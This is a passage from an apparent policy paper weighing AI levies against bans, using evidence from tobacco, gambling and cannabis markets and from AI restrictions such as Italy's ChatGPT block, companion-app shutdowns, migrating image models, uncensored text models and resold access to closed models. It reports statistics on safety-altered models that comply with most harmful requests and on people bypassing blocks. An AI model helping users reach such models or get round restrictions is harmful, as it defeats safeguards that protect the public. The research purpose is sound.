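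Neither Dutch figure is precise. The count of players comes from a panel of about 6,000 people, only 300 of whom gamble, so the 9% represents fewer than 30 people. The regulator infers spending from Google searches, and it removed three operators from the data because it suspected them of inflating their search numbers. Its estimate for the start of 2025 is now 56%, but another SBC News (2026) report gives 49% for early 2025. That gap is larger than the fall from 56% to 53% that the regulator reported for the rest of the year.

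Companies that want lower taxes pay for many of the estimates of the size of illegal markets. Tobacco companies funded KPMG's yearly study of Australia's illegal tobacco market, which put it at about 14% of consumption in 2016. The tax office's estimate for about the same time was nearer 5%. In 2026 a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry asked Philip Morris to check whether any of its companies had helped commission or pay for a newer Oxford Economics report that Philip Morris had relied on in evidence (Philip Morris Limited's *Illegal tobacco inquiry* (2026)). In gambling, the Swedish regulator dropped the consultancy H2 Gambling Capital from its sources for 2024, as the online operators' trade body pointed out when the results appeared (SoloAzar's *Gambling Authority's Latest Report Highlights Ongoing Channelization Issues in Sweden* (2025)).

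Industry funding does not make an estimate wrong. An industry-funded study put the illegal share of Australian tobacco at about 39% in 2024, and by December 2025 the government's own illicit tobacco commissioner put it as high as 60%. Tax receipts are a useful check on these estimates because neither side can easily distort them.

### Cigarettes and the Australian excise

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, reviewed the research on tobacco prices in 2011. Most estimates of price elasticity in rich countries were close to −0.4, which means a 10% price rise cuts smoking by about 4%. At that elasticity, doubling the price cuts smoking by about a quarter, since 2 to the power −0.4 is 0.76. Studies that measure smoking by taxed sales can overstate the effect, because a smoker who switches to smuggled cigarettes looks like one who has quit.

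The same elasticity can be used to estimate when a tax rise should start to reduce revenue. If tax makes up a share m of the price and sellers pass it on in full, a 1% tax rise changes revenue by about 1 + εm per cent, where ε is the price elasticity of taxed sales. With m at 0.7 and ε at −0.4, revenue rises by 0.72%. At that tax share, revenue falls only if ε is below about −1.4. Smokers do not quit that readily, so when revenue drops after a tax rise, many have probably switched to illegal sellers.

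Australia raised its tobacco excise by 25% in 2010, by 12.5% in each of eight annual steps from 2013 to 2020, and by 5% three times from 2023. These rises were on top of regular adjustments for wages. The excise on one cigarette went from about 36 cents in 2013 to more than A$1.40 in 2025. The policy seemed to work for several years. Daily smoking fell from 12.8% of people aged 14 and over in 2013 to 11% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2022–23, and revenue peaked at A$16.3 billion in 2019–20.

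Revenue then fell sharply. In December 2025 the government expected A$5.5 billion for 2025–26. That month AAP, the national news agency, reported that legal packs cost up to A$50 and illegal ones as little as A$15. Five months later the forecast had dropped to A$4.1 billion, and the budget cut expected receipts over five years by a further A$8 billion (Shteyman, in *Up in smoke*). It was the third large downgrade in little more than a year.

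The peak is slightly inflated because from July 2019 importers had to pay the tax at the border instead of when goods left the warehouse, which brought some revenue forward. Allowing for that and for the higher rate, taxed sales have fallen by about four-fifths. If legal prices rose by half over the same period, the standard elasticity implies a fall of about 15%. Some smokers quit for other reasons or took up vaping, but that cannot plausibly explain the rest. The growth of the illegal trade started earlier. The University of Sydney (2025) put the value of illicit tobacco entering the country at A$980 million in 2016–17 and more than A$6 billion in 2022–23, almost half of which got in undetected.

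One proposed remedy is to cut the tax. A press release on Medianet uses the Oxford Economics modelling to argue that the government is leaving A$67 billion in tobacco taxes uncollected by not returning to the 2019 excise rate. This figure deserves scepticism because, at the 2019 rates, the excise alone came to A$16–19 on a pack of 20, more than the A$15 that some illegal sellers charge for the whole pack. The modelling also assumes that enforcement increases legal sales in 2025–26, before any tax cut. A lower tax might win back smokers who would pay somewhat more to buy legally, but illegal cigarettes would remain cheaper.

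The Australian treasurer has refused to cut the tobacco excise, and many public health researchers agree because they think illegal trade depends more on enforcement than on tax rates. Comparisons between countries give some support to this view. A study led by the tobacco researcher Luk Joossens estimated that illegal cigarettes made up about 10% of sales in rich countries and 12% in poorer ones, although cigarettes are much cheaper in poorer countries. A 2019 World Bank review of more than 30 countries also gave more weight to governance and enforcement than to tax levels.

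Britain is the most useful comparison for Australia. Illegal packs in Britain also sell for well under half the legal price. The British tax authority estimated that smugglers supplied about a fifth of cigarettes in 2000 and about a tenth two decades later, although duty rose faster than inflation in most of those years. The main change over that period was a large anti-smuggling programme begun in 2000, along with agreements making manufacturers responsible for controlling their supply chains.

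In Canada, by contrast, smugglers supplied perhaps a third of cigarettes by 1993, after steep tax rises. The federal government and several provinces cut their taxes sharply in 1994, which quickly reduced smuggling, but smoking among young people then rose. Manufacturers had encouraged the smuggling by exporting cigarettes that they knew would return, and three of them later pleaded guilty and paid large penalties. Prosecuting the manufacturers earlier might have been an alternative to the tax cuts.

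The timing in Australia suggests that the size of the tax was not the only cause. The last 12.5% rise came in September 2020, and most of the revenue loss came afterwards. Enforcement was weak during this period. Victoria, the second most populous state, did not require tobacco shops to have a licence until 2025, and shops in several states sold illegal cigarettes openly. The high tax made illegal sales profitable, and once importers and shops had set up the trade, it could keep growing without further tax rises.

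Raising a levy on AI slowly until users leave may not be a reliable way to find a safe rate. An illegal market may start to grow at a tax rate well below the one at which officials notice it, and lowering the tax again will not necessarily close that market.

### Gambling taxes in Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain

Most countries tax online gambling as a percentage of the operator's gross gaming revenue, which is the stakes it takes less the winnings it pays out. If a slot game keeps £4 of every £100 staked and the tax is 21%, the operator has £3.16 left. At a tax of 40%, it would have to keep about £5.27 to have the same amount left. The player's expected loss is the price of the game, so this is a price rise of 32%. Players may take months to notice it, or never notice, because the tax isn't shown on a receipt and the higher price takes the form of slightly smaller or rarer wins.

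If operators passed on the full cost to players, the recent tax rises would have increased the price of gambling by about 5% in Sweden, 12% in the Netherlands and 32% in Britain.

**Sweden** opened its online market to licensed companies in 2019, when licensed sites had well under half of its competitive part. The government set a target of 90% (SBC News' *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation* (2025)). Research before the reform suggested that a tax of just over 20% would be reasonable, but officials chose 18% as a precaution, according to Vixio's *Sweden To Hike Gambling Taxes*. In July 2024 the government raised the rate to 22%, hoping to collect an extra SEK 500 million a year (Focus Gaming News' *Gambling in Sweden*).

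The operators' trade body commissioned a forecast that Sweden's gambling tax rise would cut the licensed share by 1.2 to 2.5% (Vixio's *Swedish Tax Hike Will Create Problem Gamblers, Warns Report* (2024)). The regulator put that share at 86% for 2023, 85% for 2024 and 84% for 2025. The forecast may have been about right, but the regulator's two methods differ by 11 points in the same year, so a two-point fall could easily be noise. Sweden had missed its 90% target before the tax rise.

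Respondents to the Swedish survey also gave reasons for using unlicensed sites. In 23% of the 53 answers, they gave no particular reason, and in 13% they said they had signed up to the national self-exclusion register, which blocks them from every licensed site. Another 11% believed they had a better chance of winning, and 9% mentioned better bonuses. A tax can worsen the odds and bonuses on licensed sites, but it cannot explain why self-excluded gamblers use unlicensed ones. There were too few answers to rank the reasons with confidence, but protective rules seem to push at least some of the gamblers they are meant to protect to unlicensed sites, whatever the tax rate.

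**The Netherlands** raised its gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, aiming to raise an extra €108 million in 2025 and €216 million in 2026. The gambling regulator (Kansspelautoriteit) and the finance ministry found that receipts rose by only €2 million in 2025, and they expect 2026 receipts to be €57 million above the 2024 level.

Much of the shortfall has causes other than the tax. In October 2024 the regulator limited net deposits to €700 a month, or €300 for young adults, and players can raise these limits only by showing that they can afford it. Revenue at licensed sites immediately fell sharply, then stayed fairly stable. Extra bets on a European football championship also raised the 2024 figures. After adjusting for both, the regulator and ministry estimate that the tax rises brought in an extra €83 million in 2025 and will bring in €138 million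 in 2026.

| Estimated effect of the Dutch tax rises, compared with 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue if the tax base had not changed | €116 million | €228 million |
| Revenue lost because the tax base shrank | −€33 million | −€90 million |
| Net gain | €83 million | €138 million |
| Fall in the tax base | 3% | 8% |

Even the net gain overstates what the state received. The state owns Holland Casino and most of Nederlandse Loterij, the national lottery company, so part of the tax comes out of profits it would have received anyway. The tax rises will reduce Holland Casino's profit before corporate tax by about €54 million in 2026.

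Licensed sites' share of spending fell during 2025, but it was falling before the tax went up. The regulator and the ministry say they cannot separate the tax's effect on this share from that of the deposit limits. They also describe the same numbers differently. In April 2026 the ministry called the channelling rate comparable with that of early 2025 (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026)), while the regulator expressed concern about the size of the illegal market. The limits did reduce losses on licensed sites, where the monthly average fell to about €120, more than 25% below the previous year. Nobody knows how much of the difference moved to unlicensed sites.

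Britain has made the steepest change, raising the duty on online casino games from 21% to 40% in April 2026. A new 25% rate on most online betting will follow in April 2027. The duty depends on where the player is, so a licensed company in Gibraltar pays the same as one in London (Office for Budget Responsibility, OBR). According to the accountants Price Bailey, the OBR estimated that operators would pass on up to 90% of the increase, but called the overall response uncertain.

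The government expects the changes to raise £810 million in 2026–27 and a little over £1 billion a year after that. The consultancy H2 Gambling Capital (2025) calculated that they would raise £1.6 billion if nobody changed their behaviour. By that measure, the government expects changes in behaviour to eventually remove about a third of the potential revenue. Some of that loss will come from players gambling less or switching to other kinds of gambling, rather than moving to illegal sites. H2 expects half the potential revenue to disappear, the illegal market to double and the licensed share of online casino spending to fall to 80%.

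The first official data are more reassuring. Remote gaming duty made up half of all gambling tax receipts from April to July 2026 (*UK Remote Gaming Duty Now Half Of All Gambling Tax Receipts*, 2026), up from 35% at about the same time in 2025 (*UK Betting and Gaming Statistics commentary (April 2025 to July 2025)*, 2025). If receipts from the other duties were unchanged, remote gaming duty brought in about 86% more. Since the rate rose by 90%, that would mean players' losses on licensed casino sites fell by only 2–3%.

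That calculation is rough because the two periods do not match exactly, some of the money received after April is duty on earlier play, and the abolition of bingo duty slightly reduced the other receipts. Play could also have fallen while losses held steady. If operators passed on the whole duty increase, players who lost the same total as before would have staked about a quarter less, and the receipts cannot show whether they staked the difference elsewhere.

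Company results are weaker evidence. Entain, which owns Ladbrokes, reported a 7% rise in online revenue and a 2% fall in underlying earnings for the first half of 2026 (GBC's *UK tax rise puts pressure on Gibraltar's Gaming sector*), but these figures cover several countries and include only three months at the new rate. Flutter blamed the tax for a plan to cut up to 1,400 jobs, while others in the industry said there were other causes too (Nordland (2026), *Gloom and speculation in UK market as industry reacts to Flutter restructure*). Flutter also expects to gain customers as the tax squeezes smaller rivals (Bjoerck (2026), *Scale will win in UK, but black market is the real risk*). A steep levy may therefore give the largest companies more of the legal market, which would be a serious drawback in AI, where a few companies already dominate.

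### Cannabis in Canada and California

Cannabis moved in the opposite direction, from an illegal market to a taxed one. Canada legalised it for adults in October 2018. Statistics Canada's surveys found that the share of users who bought at least some of their cannabis legally rose from 23% in 2018 to 68% in 2020, and by 2023 legal sellers took roughly 70% of spending. California opened legal shops in January 2018, but a study for its Department of Cannabis Control estimated that licensed suppliers provided only about 40% of the cannabis Californians used in 2024.

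Taxes are part of the difference. California charges an excise of 15% of the retail price, then sales tax on top, and many cities add their own tax. Canada's main excise on dried cannabis is C$1 a gram or 10% of the producer's price, whichever is higher, and ordinary sales taxes also apply.

Legal shops are also much easier to find in Canada than in California. Ontario had about 25 in spring 2019, because the province capped licences and awarded them by lottery. After it lifted the cap, the number passed 1,000 in 2021, and the province's wholesaler estimated that the legal share of the market rose from about a quarter in spring 2020 to just over half by autumn 2021. Legal prices fell at the same time, so the new shops were not the only reason. More than half of California's cities and counties allow no cannabis shops, and the state has roughly 1,200, compared with more than 3,000 in Canada,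 which has a similar population.

California's cannabis excise tax rose from 15% to 19% in July 2025. The increase was part of a 2022 deal in which the state abolished a separate tax on growers and promised to make up the lost revenue later. Legal sellers said the rise would push more customers to illegal ones, while groups running childcare and environmental programmes funded by the tax opposed a cut. The legislature returned the rate to 15% on 1 October, and it is due to stay there until 2028.

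Three months is too short to show the effect of the higher rate, and the change was small compared with the existing price gap between legal and illegal sellers. On a $100 purchase with a 9% sales tax and no city tax, the customer paid $125.35 at the old rate and $129.71 at the new one. Illegal sellers avoid these taxes, as well as the cost of laboratory tests and a licence. Reversing the rise removed about $4 of a gap of at least $30.

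The tax on growers had a different flaw. It was fixed at about $161 a pound, and wholesale prices fell steeply after legalisation. A grower selling at $1,500 a pound paid 11% of the price in tax, but one selling at $500 paid 32%. Canada's C$1 minimum works the same way, taking 10% of the price of a C$10 gram and 25% of a C$4 one. A levy per token on an AI service would soon have the same problem, because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling much faster than the price of cannabis.

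### Which rates kept most use legal

| Market | Main levy | Licensed share |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish gambling open to competition, 2025 | 22% of gross gaming revenue | about 84% of spending |
| Dutch online gambling, late 2025 | 34.2% of gross gaming revenue | about 53% of spending, 91–95% of players |
| Canadian cannabis, 2023 | C$1 a gram or 10% | about 70% of spending |
| Californian cannabis, 2024 | 15% of retail price, plus sales and local taxes | about 40% of consumption |
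| Australian tobacco, 2025 | about A$28 or more on a pack of 20 | 40–50% of sales |

Heavier levies generally go with smaller licensed shares, but the pattern is loose and the measures differ. Denmark taxes online gambling at 28%, more than Sweden, yet reports a channelling rate of 91%, according to Focus Gaming News' *Swedish report hails drop in problem gambling rates*. The same article gives rates of 91.5% for Norway and 48% for Finland, both of which had state monopolies.

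The price gap between regulated and unregulated providers matters more than the tax rate. An Australian smoker can save up to A$35 a pack. If Sweden abolished its 22% gambling tax, a slot game that keeps 4 kronor of every 100 staked could pay players 0.88 kronor more at no loss to the operator. Few people would risk an unknown website for that, but a heavy gambler who stakes 100,000 kronor a month would save 880 kronor. This is one reason a levy is likely to drive away the heaviest users first. The price of an AI subscription is easy to see, like that of a pack of cigarettes, so its users would probably notice a levy sooner than gamblers do.

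Trust in the seller also keeps people in the legal market. An unlicensed gambling site may never pay out a large win, which makes a licensed site worth some extra cost. Legal cannabis shops sell tested products, but many buyers trusted their old dealers well enough. People using an unlicensed chatbot have no winnings to lose, though they may worry about what happens to their conversations.

No one has isolated the effect of a levy on the size of an unlicensed market. The Dutch gambling tax rises came within 15 months of strict deposit limits, and Canada's legal cannabis prices fell while shops were opening. Australia's tobacco excise is the same in every state, so comparing states with strict and lax policing could show the effect of policing but not of a different tax rate. Californian cities set different cannabis taxes, but they also differ in how many shops they allow, and customers can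 buy in the next city, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the tax either.

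## Where users go when AI services are restricted

Licensed casinos and cigarette makers report their sales, so officials can at least see how much a restriction reduces legal sales. People who leave a chatbot for a model on a home computer don't report the switch, so researchers have had to rely on indirect signs. A jump in searches for ways around a block suggests that people are trying to move. A wave of model copies on another website shows that the models have moved, but not whether users followed. A growing stock of altered models shows only that a substitute exists, and it might have grown just as fast without any restriction.

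### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its objections.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked for signs that Italians were bypassing the block. They used Google searches about VPNs and the number of people using Tor, a free program that hides its users' locations. They used data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened without the block.

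On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the estimate. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. These points are on a relative scale that Google sets separately for each country, and they don't measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN. The number of people using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, but the number using its unlisted ones, which are harder to block, rose by about 9% and stayed up all week.

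Kreitmeir and Raschky call this evidence tentative. It is consistent with people searching for a way back to ChatGPT, finding one and stopping their search, but also with many of them giving up because the workaround was too much trouble. Neither measure shows how many people regained access.

Programmers' output is another clue, because those who relied on ChatGPT and lost it should have produced less. The same researchers followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after. They found no overall change in output. But less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer spent time on the chatbot's mistakes.

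The paper replaces an earlier draft that had a much more dramatic result. The draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% for two days, and suggested that they were busy getting round the block. The figure came from a sample of about 8,000 people. It counted only the publication of finished software, which is fairly rare, and applied only to programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. It is no longer good evidence of disruption.

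*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. While the block lasted, Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. The researchers also checked whether VPNs or rival chatbots could have distorted these results and concluded that any effect was small. Output would not have stayed down for a month if every user had quickly found a way round the block or an equally good substitute, so some use must have stopped.

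The fall in output alone isn't enough to work out how much ChatGPT use stopped. Suppose a third of programmers used ChatGPT and it raised their output by 25%. If they had all lost it without replacing it, total output would have fallen by 7.7%, so a fall of 6.4% would mean that about 17% of the use carried on in some form. If ChatGPT raised its users' output by 40%, the same calculation gives 46%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but neither is absurd, and they imply very different displacement shares.

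The harm ratio is easier to judge in this case because Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN got the same product with the same filters. The ratio was therefore close to 1. The authority was worried about the collection of personal data, which continued for those users.

Italy's 2023 block is also a poor guide to what would happen now. Programmers are better than most people at getting round a block, but they may have had less need to because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that many of them already used, stayed available. A user who lost a chatbot today could also choose among many more substitutes, including open-weight models that did not exist then.

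### Bans at work

Many employers forbid staff to use public AI tools. In a Gartner survey that Gomes cites, security leaders at 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were breaking such a ban. A large organisation can be included in that figure even if only one employee broke the ban.

If each organisation had 1,000 staff and noticed every breach, only about one employee in 850 would need to break the rule for 69% of organisations to report a breach. If security teams miss most breaches, the true share of employees breaking the rule could be hundreds of times higher. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate a displacement share. Employees who break these bans also often use the ordinary public version of a well-known tool, which may put the employer's secrets at risk but isn't a move to an unlicensed provider.

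### Companion apps

China restricted AI companions nationally on 15 July 2026. Its rule bans services from manipulating users' feelings in ways that lead them into poor decisions, and from aiming to replace social interaction. Services must also warn users against relying on the apps too much. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps to comply, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026).

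One user, Li Linlin, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. Some users like her tried to rebuild their characters on another service by uploading their old chats. Others uninstalled the companies' apps in protest. ByteDance steered its customers towards another of its apps, which offers AI characters and stories, but Li said it was "just not the same".

These individual cases show that some people tried to move, but not how many. The displacement share includes people who rebuilt a character on a foreign site or a home computer, but not those who accepted ByteDance's suggestion, because they stayed with a legal provider.

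Li's reaction also suggests that companion chatbots are harder to replace than other AI services. Last year's open-weight model may be good enough for conversation, but it does not come with two years of shared history. Under a levy, a user who leaves for an unlicensed app has to abandon that history or find a way to copy it, which is a strong reason to stay and pay. A ban removes that reason because the user has already lost the character. If many users feel as Li does, the difference in displacement between a ban and a levy could be unusually large for companion chatbots, though nobody has tested this.

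In the United States, Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, imposed its own restrictions in late 2025. After families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their children's suicides and self-harm, it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters and steered them towards other features such as interactive stories.

The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which made some of its figures public. It had about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). These children were still using the app almost a year after losing its main feature. Some may have been content with the stories, and others may have passed as adults.

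When the company announced the rule, it had roughly 20 million monthly users and said that less than 10% of them were under 18. That would have been fewer than 2 million children, so their number does not seem to have fallen. The comparison is shaky because the company also began estimating users' ages instead of trusting the birthdays they entered, and it may now recognise children it used to miss.

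These totals also miss a more likely kind of displacement. A child who uses Character.AI for its stories may have open-ended conversations on another app, and the company would still count them as a user who stayed. To detect this, a researcher would need to know all the apps the child uses, not just whether one account is active.

The bankruptcy could be a better test than the age rule was. If the app closes, millions of adults and children will lose it on the same day, and firms that measure app use could see what those users open in the following weeks. But a bankrupt company can also keep operating or sell the service, in which case there would be no sudden loss to study.

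### Nudification sites

Several sellers of nudification tools have shut down or withdrawn from particular places. DeepNude shut down within days of becoming famous in 2019, but people who had already downloaded the program kept sharing copies. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular sites, and by mid-2025 ten such sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California. In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator announced that a company had withdrawn three widely used services from the country, where they had been attracting about 100,000 visits a month.

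These figures describe sellers, so they don't show what users do next. Someone who finds a site blocked may try the next search result, use a VPN, install an image model or drop the idea, and the site's recorded visits from that place fall to zero in all four cases. The same uncertainty applies to the drop in explicit images from Grok after X put the feature behind a paywall.

The Australian case would be the easiest to investigate. Firms that estimate web traffic could check whether Australian visits to the remaining nudification sites rose as the 100,000 monthly visits disappeared. A rise of 30,000 visits a month would suggest a displacement share of around 30%, at least among people who kept using websites. This estimate would miss people who used a VPN or switched to a model at home. Home users matter because, in the DeepNude case, shutting down the seller did not remove the copies.

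### Image models that changed address

More is known about where models go than about where users go. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models that their makers advertise for uses the sites restrict or prohibit. They found 23,947 of these models, which they call "Monets", dating from October 2022 to May 2026.

The total overstates the number of distinct models because the researchers counted each version and each copy separately, and about 41% of the models were copies that one site had taken from another. They used GPT-5 to sort the models by purpose, and it agreed with human experts about 90% of the time. About three-quarters of the models produce sexual images, 38% imitate copyrighted characters, and some do both. Only 935, or 4%, imitate real people. Most of the models therefore produce sexual or unauthorised drawings of fictional characters,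 which many people would consider much less harmful than nudification.

The clearest sign of movement came in April 2025. Civitai, the site with the most of these models, tightened its rules on 23 April. The next day, many of its models appeared on CivArchive, an archive that publishes no content rules. Nearly half of the study's models from that month, across all eight sites, arrived on CivArchive that day.

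Wang and colleagues describe this as a mass migration. That is a fair description of the models, but it is much less clear that any people migrated. CivArchive lists models from other sites and links to copies of their files, so a few volunteers adding models in bulk could have produced the whole increase. The models' makers mostly stayed on Civitai, where they added 451 such models in April and 446 in May, after the new rules had come in.

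The download figures may not show that users moved. The average model of this kind on CivArchive had about 23,000 downloads, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai. But CivArchive takes its models' details from other sites and may have copied their download totals too. People who archive models may also prefer popular ones.

The archive makes removal less effective. Wang and colleagues found that 997 of the 8,318 models on CivArchive (11.99%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. These are about 4% of all 23,947 models. The study does not report how many such models Civitai removed in total, so its figures don't show what share of banned models survived.

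A surviving copy of a model matters most to people who know it exists and can run it. Wang and colleagues found that two companies offered 3,930 of these models over the internet, so people could use them without a powerful computer. The companies do not publish usage figures.

The researchers also tested 170 of the models. When requests matched a model's advertised purpose, a scoring program rated the images 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. The general-purpose models they were built from scored 3.07 across all the test requests. The comparison is rough because the sets of requests differ, but it suggests that someone who lost a specialised model could get fairly similar images from a general-purpose one. That would not hold for a model that imitates one particular person, which is the kind most likely to hurt somebody.

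### The supply of altered text models

Concern about unlicensed supply extends beyond sexual images. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted text models whose names or descriptions suggest that someone has altered them to refuse fewer requests. By September 2025, Hugging Face hosted 8,608 of them, about 0.4% of its models. The search terms included "roleplay" as well as "uncensored", so some of these models may be no more dangerous than the originals.

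New altered models appeared fastest in the second half of 2024. Earlier jumps tended to follow releases of major open-weight models, and growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable ones came out. Hobbyists seem to alter whatever models are new. If restrictions on hosted chatbots drove the supply of altered models, the jumps should follow those restrictions.

People had downloaded the altered models about 43 million times, mostly from a small number of accounts. A single popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million downloads. Downloads overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine every day downloads it again each time.

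Other counts also show a large supply. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that models altered this way now outnumber those altered by other methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models and found that a third of them had spread to five other sites.

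The three totals count different things, so they don't show a trend. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, such as the original version of Mistral 7B, a common starting point for developers that has been downloaded more than 19 million times. NPR's figures cover only one method of alteration. The tenfold rise they show is real, but it is a rise in supply, partly because new tools let people without expertise make such models.

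Sokhansanj tested whether the alterations work by putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones, all small enough to run on high-end home computers. These included requests for help with planning fraud, spreading election disinformation and evading regulations. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

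The compliance rates of 80.0% for altered models and 19.2% for unaltered ones do not establish a harm ratio of about 4. Both sets of models were downloadable, whereas a licensed service usually adds filters and can close a customer's account. The ratio also depends heavily on which unaltered models are used, since one of the five complied with 39% of the requests and the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests tested Chinese rules on subjects such as social stability, and most readers elsewhere would not consider answers to them harmful. The test also measured willingness to answer, not competence, so a compliant answer may be useless.

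The ratio would be even less informative for companion chatbots. A lonely user can become dependent through thousands of ordinary conversations without ever making a request that a safe model would refuse. The important factors are whether the unlicensed app encourages longer sessions, detects a crisis or lets children in, and Sokhansanj's test covers none of these.

Evidence about actual users is thin. NPR reports that people on X said they used altered models to make pornography, that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended an altering tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. These anecdotes show that dangerous people are interested in such tools, but not that a licensed service's refusal led them to use them.

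Uncensored web services may matter more than home use because anyone can use them. Lin and colleagues found 52 among the 188 AI web apps they examined. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, about a thousandth of Character.AI's audience a year later. But there are many such apps, and even a small one can do a lot of harm if its users are people other services have turned away.

### Resold access to closed models

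People who can't get access from a closed provider can sometimes buy it through one of the provider's customers. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, but intermediaries there have relayed customers' requests through accounts registered elsewhere. The Chinese authorities acted against these relay services in 2026, trying to stop people from getting around both the companies' restrictions and the state's own.

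Criminals also use resold access. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

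The warning is good evidence that intruders use unlicensed supply, but it does not show that restrictions pushed them into it. An attacker might choose an open model because it costs less, and would then have used it even if closed services had been unrestricted. Resold access is easier to police than a downloaded model, because requests still pass through the closed provider's filters and the provider can close the account once it notices the pattern. But hundreds of strangers may be sharing one customer's name, so the provider's record of who asked for what is wrong.

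A levy still applies to resold access if the state charges the provider by volume, whereas a ban on selling to a whole class of people fails completely each time a reseller supplies someone in that class. If the reseller uses a stolen account, however, the account's owner pays the levy, so it would raise money but do little to deter the intruder.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has several advantages as a natural experiment. It was sudden, affected a known group of paying customers, and ended on a known date, 1 July. The open-weight GLM-5.2 also became available for download within four days.

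Release dates and test scores show that customers had alternatives, but not that anyone used them. Customers could instead have moved to an older Anthropic model or to OpenAI, and neither move would count as displacement to unlicensed supply. For a company with a deadline, switching to another hosted model would have been much easier than installing a very large one.

Anthropic, its competitors and the services that route requests among many companies' models hold the usage records that could settle the question. If use of GLM-5.2 rose in mid-June and fell again in early July, the withdrawal would be the most likely cause. If it rose and stayed up, the cause would be harder to identify, since a good new model attracts users anyway. Comparing former Fable customers with customers who had never used it would help separate the two causes. Even then, the routing services' records would not include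 downloads for use on private machines.

### What the break-even sum still lacks

The evidence on AI supports only rough claims about two terms in the break-even calculation: the share of use that moves to unlicensed supply under a ban (b) and the harm ratio (k).

The Italian results imply that b is above zero and below one, and the Chinese reports also indicate that some people move. The evidence does not justify a narrower range. The spread of image models and the growing number of altered text models make a high b possible, but people may not use a substitute even when it is easy to reach.

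The harm per use after users switch, relative to the restricted service (k), depends on the route they take. It is close to 1 for someone who reaches the same chatbot through a VPN and probably not much higher for resold access. For altered text models, k could be several times higher where the harm comes from answering dangerous requests. If harm rose in proportion to the share of such requests that a model answers, Sokhansanj's averages would put k at about 4.2. A ban would then do more harm than no rule if more than about 24% of the harmful use moved to altered models. Italy's 6.4% fall in output is compatible with displacement above or below that share.

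No AI service appears to have faced a graduated levy, so there is no evidence on the share of users who would move (d) or stay (s) under one. This is a serious gap for supporters of levies, who need d to be much smaller than b. Evidence from tobacco cannot fill it, because a downloaded model, unlike a smuggled cigarette, is often free.

A useful study would follow the same people before and after a restriction. Researchers would recruit participants in several places, only some of which were about to restrict a service, and record, with consent, which apps, websites and local AI programs they used. They would start several months before the rule took effect and continue for at least a year. Comparing the service's former users in restricted places with similar users elsewhere would show how much of their use stopped, moved to other legal services or moved to unlicensed ones. Brief surveys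 could ask about harm, and researchers could use hosted providers' records to weight each user by past misuse.

Such a panel would have to be large. If 1% of adults used the service in question, a panel of 20,000 would contain about 200 users. Even if all of them faced the restriction, researchers could estimate a displacement share of 25% only to within about six percentage points. People who make abusive images would also be among the least likely to let anyone record what they do, so a study of nudification would need to draw on police and victims' reports as well. Companion chatbots are a better place to start, because they have many more users, most of whom have little reason to hide their use.

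The levy would be easier to study than the ban. A company could raise a companion app's price by different amounts for randomly chosen groups of customers, and the panel's records would show where those who cancelled went next. That would give d and s for each price without any new law, though customers might react differently to a price rise they knew was a tax.

The New York and Connecticut rules on chatbots for minors take effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers who want to measure the rules' effects need to record what children use before that date, because afterwards they will have to rely on children's memories of what they did before.

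## Whether a levy can be matched to risk

A levy that rises with risk has to be based on a measure that is cheap to collect and tracks harm closely enough that a seller who lowers the measure also lowers the harm. Governments have looked for such measures for gambling, alcohol, cannabis and nicotine, with mixed results.

### Gambling rates by product

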